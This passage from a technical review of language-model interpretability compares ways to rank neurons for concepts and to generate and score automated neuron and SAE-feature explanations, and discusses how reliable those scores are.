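Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels of a concept that fits a neuron. In one test they removed half of the positive labels at random, and in the other they added about as many false positive labels as there were true ones. A score should fall in both cases, and to pass it had to fall for more than 90 percent of neurons. They also measured how well each score ranked correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones, using neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer. A perfect result is 1.

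| | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |

Oikarinen and colleagues test AUROC and average precision in two directions. The table gives the results for the direction used here, which they call "inverse", where the neuron's activation predicts the concept. They rate inverse average precision as borderline because it failed in simulations when exactly half the inputs contained the concept.

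The difference of means and AUROC can fail to reveal missing labels, as with neuron B. If 50 of the 100 years lose their labels, they join the 9,900 other tokens and barely change that group's average. The difference of means falls from 2 to 1.99 and AUROC stays above 0.99, while the correlation falls to 0.71 and average precision to 0.5.

Correlation looks like the best default, though the label tests compare concepts for a given neuron, not neurons for a given concept. The choice of measure matters less for common concepts, since Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to rare ones. The concept is common in a template as short as "The capital of Canada is", where it accounts for one word in five.

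### The probe-free ranking

The simple ranking that Antverg and Belinkov tested on multilingual BERT is a difference of means, extended to attributes with more than two labels:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,\,z'} \left|\,q_j(z) - q_j(z')\,\right|$$

$q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s average activation over all words with label $z$. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is less active on past-tense verbs can rank as high as one that is more active on them. The ranking compares past-tense verbs with present-tense verbs, not verbs with all other words, so it finds neurons whose activation varies within the concept. Neuron B in the example above would get a score of zero if the labels were individual years.

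The ranking is fairly consistent across languages. For grammatical number in the seventh layer, Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with about 13 by chance.

When Antverg and Belinkov shifted the chosen neurons towards another label, the probe-free ranking usually needed fewer neurons. For English tense, its effect levelled off at 30 neurons in each of three layers, with 34 to 46 percent of predictions changing as intended. The better of the two probe-based rankings reached 37 to 51 percent but needed 50 to 60 neurons. For Spanish number in the last layer, the probe-free ranking reached 40 percent with 80 neurons, while the probe-based rankings reached 23 percent with 150 neurons and 16 percent with 140.

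It also caused more unwanted changes. In the test on Spanish gender described earlier, 37 percent of predictions changed only in gender, but 49 percent changed in some way. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the ranking also picks neurons that the model uses for other attributes.

Part of the probe-free ranking's success may come from the design of the test. The intervention shifts each neuron's activation by a multiple of the difference between its averages for the two labels, with larger multiples for higher-ranked neurons. The probe-free ranking places neurons with the largest differences first, so it produces a bigger total change than other rankings do with the same number of neurons. Setting neurons to zero would avoid this, but in the second layer about 400 of the 768 neurons could usually be zeroed without affecting the output.

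### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ranked units by average precision and called the best ones "expert units". They labelled whole sentences instead of tokens and used each unit's highest activation in the sentence. Their 1,641 concepts are word senses from WordNet, a dictionary database, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and a similar number that don't. They scored 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, including attention block outputs as well as feed-forward neurons.

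For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences don't contain the keyword, so a unit that fires on the token "bird" could score almost perfectly without distinguishing any meanings. For the other 297 concepts, both sets of sentences contain the same word in different senses, so the token alone can't separate them. GPT-2 Large had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997 for 15 percent of the first group, but a unit that reached at least 0.985 for only 3 percent of the second. This suggests that many expert units are mostly token detectors.

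Some overlaps between the top units for different concepts seem to reflect meaning. In another model, RoBERTa-Large, the top units for "chair" as furniture overlap with those for "table" and "bed", while the top units for "chair" as a professorship overlap with those for "fellow" and "director".

Suau and colleagues then fixed the top units at values typical of sentences containing the concept and had GPT-2 Large continue "Once upon a time". In their examples for "bird", the text contained no birds with 40 units fixed, mentioned house sparrows with 60, and broke down into repetitions of "bird" with 200.

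In a later paper, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) measured such effects more systematically. They fixed the top 30 units for "man" while the model continued "The nurse said that". This raised the probability of "he" more than fixing any lower-ranked group of 30 or random groups did. The effect generally fell with rank, but a group as low as ranks 121 to 150 showed a rise, so the order isn't perfect. In a test on 1,037 sentence openings about occupations, fixing a median of about 15 units for "woman" or 4 for "man" was enough to make "he" and "she" equally likely. However, setting expert units to zero did not effectively remove a concept.

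*Whispering Experts* (2024) uses AUROC instead, with the aim of making models produce less toxic text. AUROC has the same chance level, 0.5, for every concept, whereas the chance level of average precision depends on how common the concept is. The method reduces the activation $a$ of every unit that scores above chance:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \bigl(1 - 2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)\bigr)\,a$$

The formula sets a perfect detector's activation to zero, and it doesn't require choosing how many units to change. In the example above, it would halve neuron A's activation and set neuron B's to zero. It would also cut neuron C's activation by about 94 percent, although most of C's activity is unrelated to years.

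Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, applied the average-precision ranking to personality traits in Llama 3 8B, using 60 questionnaire statements that each belong to one of five traits. In a single layer, they raised the activations of the top 30 percent of neurons for one trait and lowered those for another. A probe reading that layer then switched to the intended trait in more than 80 percent of cases for some traits, but the change had almost no effect on the model's own answer. Changing neurons across the whole model produced the intended trait in the answer at most about half the time, and often produced a third trait instead.

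Sixty statements are very few for ranking the about 459,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B. If the neurons' values were independent random numbers, the best neuron would still correlate at roughly 0.55 with any given trait. Harada and Hamada also used the same statements to choose the neurons and to test them.

### Separating a concept from its token

Token-based rankings can't distinguish two uses of the same token. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, deals with this by changing the comparison text. For the Python "for" loop, one set of prompts contains real loops and the other contains the token "for" in strings, comments, names or other grammatical roles. Each neuron's score is the difference between its means on the two sets:

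$$\text{score} = \text{mean}_{\text{loop}}\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{s}\right) - \text{mean}_{\text{other}}\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code, measured separately for different kinds of token and positions in the prompt. Using cruder versions of $s$ changed the set of neurons in the top 5 percent more than drawing new prompts did.

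Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. The token "for" can appear in a loop or in a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list), and the top 5 percent of neurons for these two uses overlapped by only about 25 percent. Chance alone would produce a 5 percent overlap, and two sets of prompts for the same construct overlapped by 87 percent. A ranking based on the token alone would have given one list for both uses.

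The chosen neurons also affected the model's predictions. Wilam set the top 5 percent to zero and measured the loss, or prediction error, at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. At the end of the model's main training, zeroing these neurons raised the loss more than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average in 14 of 16 constructs. The median difference was 0.40 nats, and the difference for "try" statements was 5.95 nats. The contrast with Suau and colleagues' failure to remove concepts may be partly due to the number of units, since 5 percent of this model's neurons is 7,373.

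### What the ranking needs and what it leaves out

To build a ranking, a researcher must first name the concept and label text for it. A list of strings is enough to label days of the week, but each occurrence of "May" needs its own label to separate the month from the verb. A modest number of examples may be enough. Wilam found that a median of 56 prompts in each set gave nearly the same scores as all 720.

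Every ranking has a top 1 percent, even if no neuron in the layer represents the concept. Shuffling the labels and ranking again shows how high the scores would be by chance. When Wilam did this for 31 constructs, the overall response to the real labels was at least seven times the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five models copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. They ranked single numbers in the output of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons, once by how much information each number gives about the type of prompt and once by how much zeroing it hurts the answer. The two rankings put the same number first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top numbers differed but came from the same attention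 head. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several numbers carry the same information, so the model can do without any one of them.

The ranking also gives no description of an unfamiliar neuron. One could score a neuron on a long list of concepts, such as the 1,641 word senses that Suau and colleagues used, and label it with the best match. But if what the neuron responds to isn't on the list, the best match will be wrong or incomplete.

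## How language models write neuron explanations and how these are scored

To describe an unfamiliar neuron without a list of candidate concepts, researchers show a language model some text that activates the neuron and ask what the activating tokens have in common. They then need a way to check the answer.

### Explain, simulate and score

Atkinson and Feucht describe OpenAI's 2023 method, which uses GPT-4 twice for each neuron:

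1. The researchers run 50,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 on which the neuron activates most strongly.
2. GPT-4 acts as the explainer. It receives some of these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and some text without activations, and predicts an activation for each token.
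4. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The simulator's prediction can fall between whole numbers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain that it is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability $P_i(k)$ that the simulator gives to each number $k$ at token $i$:

$$s_i = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,P_i(k), \qquad \text{simulation score} = \text{corr}(a, s)$$

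If the simulator assigns activations of 0, 5 and 10 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its prediction is the expected value, 2.5. Scoring a token lookup table works the same way, with its entries as the predictions.

The explanation is a compressed and generalised form of the same data that goes into a token table. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used a version of OpenAI's prompt on SAE features. The excerpts and activations for one feature took up 457 tokens on average, and the explanation 9.

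Most explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored badly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about a third of a percent of the total, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the explanation raised scores, as did using a larger model to write the explanations, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. Scores dropped sharply for neurons in larger models.

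Polysemantic neurons are partly responsible for the low scores. The OpenAI team searched for directions that are easier to explain than single neurons, by alternately explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, the average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. However, some improvement was to be expected because the search optimises the score itself.

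The team checked that people prefer explanations with higher simulation scores. They also defined an ablation score, computed by putting the simulated activations back into the model, but mostly used the correlation because it takes much less compute.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the simulator must make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ask the simpler question of whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Such an explanation already captures most of the feature's behaviour, because SAE features are inactive on almost all text.

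In detection, a language model receives the explanation and a mix of excerpts, and picks out the ones that activate the feature. An early version by EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 20 random excerpts that didn't activate the feature.

In fuzzing, a language model reads excerpts that all activate the feature. Each excerpt has delimiters around some of its tokens, and the model has to tell which excerpts have them around the tokens that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 excerpts, with the delimiters around the activating tokens in 50 and around random other tokens in the other 20.

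Comparing an explanation's fuzzing and detection scores can reveal that it covers only tokens and misses their context. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in legal documents and the explanation is "the word 'the'". This explanation scores well in fuzzing, where the wrong marks are on other words, but badly in detection, because almost every English excerpt contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores.

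Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 excerpts per feature, costs an estimated 588 dollars for detection, 676 for fuzzing and 3,600 for simulation. People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, EleutherAI found its scoring model mostly failed to identify the wrongly marked excerpts in fuzzing, even though the marks were on random tokens.

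The choice of excerpts affects the explanation as well as its score. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations writes concise, specific explanations that rule out other text well but miss many weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range produce broader explanations, which are sometimes too vague to be informative. In the same tests, neurons scored significantly lower than SAE features, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token.

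Some features don't need a written explanation because a list of tokens already describes them well. To find them, EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80 percent of their activations. It then placed each of these tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature still fired. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of features passed this test.

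### Trained explainers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to write explanations for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained it further on the best candidate for each. The resulting explainer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron, and they kept the one with the highest simulation score. They also trained a small simulator to make so much scoring affordable. The database of explanations cost about 21,000 dollars, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

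The paper shows five candidate explanations for one neuron in the last layer. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a description about capital letters scored 0.28. The best candidate, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". This list is closer to a token table without the numbers than to a verbal explanation.

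Choi and colleagues also changed the explainer's prompt. They left the text intact and highlighted the tokens with high activations, instead of putting a number after every token, and this raised the scores. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered them.

Choi and colleagues compared their automated explanations with those of a human expert on 100 neurons. The expert saw the same excerpts and could revise each explanation after seeing its score. The automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The trained simulator had learned from machine-written explanations and might favour them, so they repeated the test with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B simulator, which gave 0.38 for the automated explanations and 0.34 for the expert's. The expert tried about three explanations per neuron, while the automated method could choose from 25. Having more attempts to choose from raises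 the best score even if the individual explanations are no better, so the result doesn't show that the explainer writes better individual explanations than the expert.

### Agents that test their explanations

All the methods described so far generate explanations from a fixed set of excerpts. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also runs experiments. GPT-5 proposes four explanations of an SAE feature from the ten excerpts that activate it most strongly, then writes a sentence to test each explanation. The system runs the sentence through the model and measures the feature's activation. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test.

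In two cases, SAGE's tests replaced a broad category with particular tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations, had described one feature in Qwen3-4b as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". In SAGE's tests, "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, and its explanation became the ending of "can't". The explanation of another feature changed from land-based contexts, such as habitats and animals, to the token "terrestrial" and fragments of it.

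Han and colleagues scored explanations on generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half of the feature's highest known activation. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71. These averages cover only ten features per layer.

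SAGE's larger gain, in generative accuracy, is the less convincing of the two because SAGE accepts an explanation when sentences written from it activate the feature, which is almost what generative accuracy measures. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated text favour explanations that are too specific. If a feature fires on every negative contraction, the explanation "can't" would still produce sentences that activate it.

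Researchers can also evaluate an agent by checking whether it reproduces a published analysis, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorised that analysis. Measuring activations on new sentences, as Han and colleagues do, greatly reduces this risk.

### Explanations in a formal language

Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language might avoid the ambiguity of phrases like "related to". The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are an attempt at this. They have three basic elements:

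- A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

An explanation can combine these elements in sequence, offer alternatives or require a context. For example, an explanation that requires a colour in a political context matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A single symbol is roughly a token table with one entry, and a program can apply it without a language model. A language model or a person still has to decide what belongs to a field or context.

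Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of free-text explanation on SAE features. One used OpenAI's prompt with a number for each token, and the other used highlighted text. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all of them. The mean scores for GPT-2 Small were:

| | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, numbered tokens | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
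| Free text, highlighted tokens | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Clarity measures whether text written from the explanation activates the feature more than random text does. Purity is the average precision when a language model uses the explanation to pick out activating excerpts. The steering score measures whether the explanation matches what the model writes when the feature's activation is raised.

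Boggust and colleagues are too generous in concluding that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text, at least compared with the better free-text prompt. Semantic regexes nearly match it on clarity but do worse on the other four scores in the table. The steering gap also appears in both sets of Gemma-2-2B features, at 0.38 against 0.49 and 0.28 against 0.40. Having to learn the semantic regex language from a short description might have held GPT-4o-mini back, but with the more capable GPT-4o, semantic regexes also scored lower than the better free text on detection, fuzzing and purity.

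The formal language makes explanations shorter and more consistent. When the explainer received different samples of the same feature's excerpts, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6 percent of the time. It produced identical free-text explanations 12.2 percent of the time with numbered tokens and 0 percent with highlighted ones.

In a study with 24 AI experts, participants wrote phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that shouldn't. Semantic regexes worked at least as well as free-text descriptions for 9 of 12 features. One feature fires on variants of "expected to", but its free-text description included a note that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant took this literally and wrote a sentence about the phrase's meaning, expecting no activation, but the feature fired strongly. The extra words in free text can also help. For a feature that fires on days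 of the week in full sentences, the semantic regex led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

The semantic regexes also became longer and more abstract in later layers, with more categories and fewer single elements. This is consistent with token tables becoming less accurate in deeper layers.

### Which scores penalise a bad explanation

The tests by Oikarinen and colleagues that remove or add concept labels also apply to scores for written explanations. Removing labels imitates an explanation that is too narrow, and adding them imitates one that is too broad. In this table, unlike the one for neuron rankings, the explanation's labels predict whether the neuron fires:

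| | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Average precision | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |

Correlation, average precision, F1, cosine similarity and intersection over union (the overlap between the activating inputs and those the explanation covers) all pass both tests. However, cosine similarity depends heavily on the neuron's average activation.

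Top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used for some of its scores, mixes excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. This saves money because random sampling alone would need more excerpts, since a small sample may contain no activations. But it makes correlation fail the test for broad explanations.

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If "stop" appears 1,000 times in a million tokens and the feature fires equally strongly on 100 of these, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has a correlation of only 0.32 with the feature on the full text. A top-and-random sample might contain 20 excerpts with "don't stop" or "won't stop" and five random excerpts of 65 tokens. The random excerpts usually contain no "stop", so the explanation can appear perfect.

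Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating tokens, has the same weakness. The explanation covers all 100 activating tokens and wrongly includes 900 of the 999,900 others, so its balanced accuracy is above 0.999, but its F1 is 0.18. This matters because researchers usually report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy or AUROC.

Switching to F1 wouldn't help much if the random excerpts contain no near misses, so EleutherAI tried using excerpts that activate similar features as counterexamples. Even with good counterexamples, evaluation data can contain shortcuts that make it possible to score explanations without reading them, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes.

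### How much the score depends on the pipeline

A score may also change when someone repeats the test with different excerpts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this for SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effects with those of changing the type of SAE.

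For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the random draw of excerpts accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11 percent, for detection scores in Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50 percent. A comparison of two SAEs based on one draw from one corpus may therefore mostly reflect the choice of excerpts.

To find out whether individual features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

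$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across repeated tests. A value of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency. The results for Pythia-160M were:

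| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | -0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Detection is the most stable score overall, though its stability is still poor when the excerpts change. Fuzzing is the only one of the three that depends heavily on wording. This is hard to reconcile with its good agreement with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but a score can match human judgement on average and still be unreliable for a particular feature.

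Some of the variation in scores between corpora may reflect real differences in the text, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But the Pile and C4 both contain general text, and their lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict. Average scores change much less between corpora than the scores of individual features, so they hide this variation.

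Explanations can also differ greatly depending on which model writes them. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists two explanations written with OpenAI's prompt format. GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the unit responds to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5 wrote that it responds to mentions of a particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals.

Choi and colleagues found much better agreement between scores on two sets of excerpts. For 100 neurons, the scores were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. Choi and colleagues took the strongest activations from a corpus of billions of tokens, whereas van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. The smaller samples probably explain part of the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues' study also covers only one layer per model, one scoring model and at most 267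 features per condition, and it doesn't test neurons.

They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting how well the results agree. Comparing the wording of the explanations can't replace this, because the wording stays similar even when the scores change a lot.

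## Which predicts activations better: token tables or written explanations

OpenAI compared token tables with GPT-4's explanations in 2023. Later studies have mostly compared written explanations with weaker baselines, such as explanations of other neurons, so they show how accurate the explanations are but not whether a token table would predict activations better.

### OpenAI's three-way comparison

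Atkinson and Feucht describe three predictors that OpenAI compared across the layers of GPT-2 XL:

- a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token
- GPT-4's explanation of the top entries in that table
- GPT-4's ordinary explanation, written from excerpts that strongly activate the neuron

A token table predicts activations directly, while a written explanation needs a simulator to turn it into numbers. If the table predicts activations better than an explanation written from its entries, the loss comes from summarising the list in a phrase and then simulating the phrase. A difference between that explanation and one written from tokens in context mostly reflects what GPT-4 gains from seeing the context.

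Atkinson and Feucht show the results as a plot, without numbers for individual layers, and don't say in the text which method scores higher. They report that scores are generally low and fall with depth. They plot scores on top-and-random excerpts separately and describe them as more encouraging. The average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 comes from such excerpts, so it can't replace the missing numbers.

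In theory, the table should do best in the early layers, where most unigram neurons are. Deeper neurons generally depend more on context, which only an explanation can take into account. But the scores of GPT-4's ordinary explanations also fall with depth, so they don't seem to benefit much from this advantage.

SASC, a method Atkinson and Feucht also describe, provides some separate evidence of how much is lost when a phrase replaces a list. It gives a language model the short word sequences that most activate a unit and asks for a summary. Researchers tested it on artificial units built to respond to a known description, such as "contains sarcasm". The summary recovered the description for 88 percent of them, and for about 67 percent when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text. Real neurons are probably harder to summarize, since each artificial unit responds to one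 thing that has a name.

OpenAI also tested a baseline that uses the model's weights instead of recorded activations. It multiplies a token's starting vector by the neuron's input weights, so it gives a value even for tokens that never occur in the corpus.

### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's best explanations predict when a neuron fires. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a set of strings and counted it as correct if the neuron activated positively on those strings and no others.

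Each explanation needed two sets of test sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron doesn't fire on one of these words or phrases, the explanation's precision falls. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each sequence fits the explanation. Sequences that don't fit lower the explanation's recall. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling, so a program checked the explanations about the form of a word.

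The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. About a third of the words that fit an explanation didn't activate the neuron, and the explanation covered half of the words that did. Explanations about the form of a word, which are the closest to a token table, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these neurons a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. But all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weak over such a narrow range. The test is also strict about recall, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, while GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the strongest activations.

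Some explanations miss activations because the neuron also fires on the opposite of the explained concept. Huang and colleagues found this in at least six of the 100 explanations with recall errors that they inspected. A neuron explained as "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" also fired on "above". To test another neuron, explained as small or minor changes, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The activations on the two sets of adjectives had similar distributions, so the neuron seems to respond to the size of a change, whether small or large.

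A neuron explained as "days of the week" also fired consistently on names like "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it didn't fire on days that didn't follow "on". A token table would include "Google", which the explanation leaves out. But it would share the explanation's other error, because it would give "Thursday" the same value with or without "on" in front of it. In most of the cases that Huang and colleagues inspected, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation, and a table can list unrelated tokens as easily as related ones.

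Huang and colleagues didn't test a token table in this audit. Their only baseline paired neurons with explanations at random, and its F1 was zero. But when they trained a linear probe to predict the concept from several neurons at once, random neurons did almost as well as selected ones. The F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer.

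### Why broad explanations keep high scores

Huang and colleagues explain how an explanation can have a high simulation score and still be wrong half the time. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "year 2000 and 2001". If half the test words are "2001", its precision is 0.5. But OpenAI computed the simulation score on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

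$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 percent. Raising that chance to 50 percent would take almost 700 random excerpts. Explanations that are too narrow are much more likely to lower the score, because they miss some of the strong activations in the five top excerpts.

OpenAI's team noticed during the project that explanations were often too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which has several of the same authors, criticises the 2023 score for depending disproportionately on recall. It instead uses an improved version of Neuron to Graph, whose token patterns are less expressive than English but let a program measure precision and recall with little compute. Paulo and colleagues say that researchers have traditionally computed simulation scores only on activating excerpts, which leaves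 out even the five random excerpts.

A token table avoids the mistake about 2001 because it uses each token's average activation over the corpus. If "2001" occurs in the corpus and never activates the neuron, its entry is zero. But the table is wrong about the feature that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop", because it predicts the same activation for every "stop". It therefore scores the same as the explanation "the word 'stop'", which does badly on ordinary text but can appear perfect on top-and-random excerpts.

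The correct explanation, which mentions the word before "stop", couldn't score any higher on those excerpts. The table and the explanation can therefore tie on them, even though only the explanation captures the context.

### Rules that ignore the text

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen tested how well a rule can predict activations without using the explanation or the text. Chen sampled 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, which include GPT-4's prediction for every token in the scoring excerpts. The files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for tokens in the other excerpts.

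| Predictor | Uses the explanation | Uses the text | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle token of each excerpt | No | No | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B simulator | Yes | Yes | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 simulator | Yes | Yes | 0.160 |
| Jev | Yes | Yes | 0.197 |
| First five excerpts | No | No | 0.227 |
| True mean of each excerpt | No | No | 0.288 |

Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The last row is an upper bound, not a usable rule, because it requires the neuron's actual activations.

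The rule about the first five excerpts scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it didn't see the order of the excerpts. The result shows how well a predictor can score knowing only which excerpts activate the neuron strongly.

The rule can get a score of this size just by picking out the right half of the text. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on a tenth of the tokens in the five top excerpts, which make up that half, and on nothing else. The rule is wrong about 90 percent of the tokens in those excerpts, but its correlation with the neuron is still 0.23.

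Unlike a token table, Chen's rule can't distinguish two tokens in the same excerpt. It also only works on excerpts that someone has already sorted by the neuron's activation, whereas a table works on any new text. For the neuron in the example, a table could have a correlation of 1 if the activating tokens always activate the neuron, or close to zero if the same tokens are common elsewhere without activating it. The rule outperformed GPT-4, but Chen didn't test a table, so this isn't evidence that a table would outperform GPT-4 too.

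To separate the two kinds of skill, Chen splits the correlation into a part within excerpts and a part between them:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta_s^2} \;+\; r_b\,\eta_s\,\hat\eta_s$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting their respective excerpt means, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt means. $\eta_s^2$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and $\hat\eta_s^2$ is the same share for the predictions. This share is the correlation ratio used earlier, with positions grouped by excerpt instead of by token.

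A rule that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has no variance within excerpts, so $\hat\eta_s = 1$ and the first term disappears. GPT-4's predictions had an average $r_w$ of 0.143, compared with 0.165 for Jev's, so they contain some information about individual tokens. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 (0.027 out of 0.037) came from the second term, so Jev was mainly better at telling strong excerpts from weak ones.

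*Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes an early sign of the same problem. In the work it summarises, some directions in the residual stream stayed highly active across an entire excerpt. GPT-4's explanations were good enough to tell these excerpts from random ones, but not to explain which tokens within an excerpt had higher activations.

### Shuffling the explanations

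A simple way to check that a simulator uses the explanation is to give it another neuron's explanation and score it again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation contributed little to it. With shuffled explanations, Jev's average score on the 400 neurons fell from 0.197 to 0.017. Two open models of the same general kind as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the right explanations, and Chen couldn't distinguish these scores from the ones they got with the wrong explanations.

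Chen also built a cleaner test for 49 SAE features in GPT-2 small. For most features, the test has five passages that activate the feature and five random passages. The activating passages are 64 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere in them.

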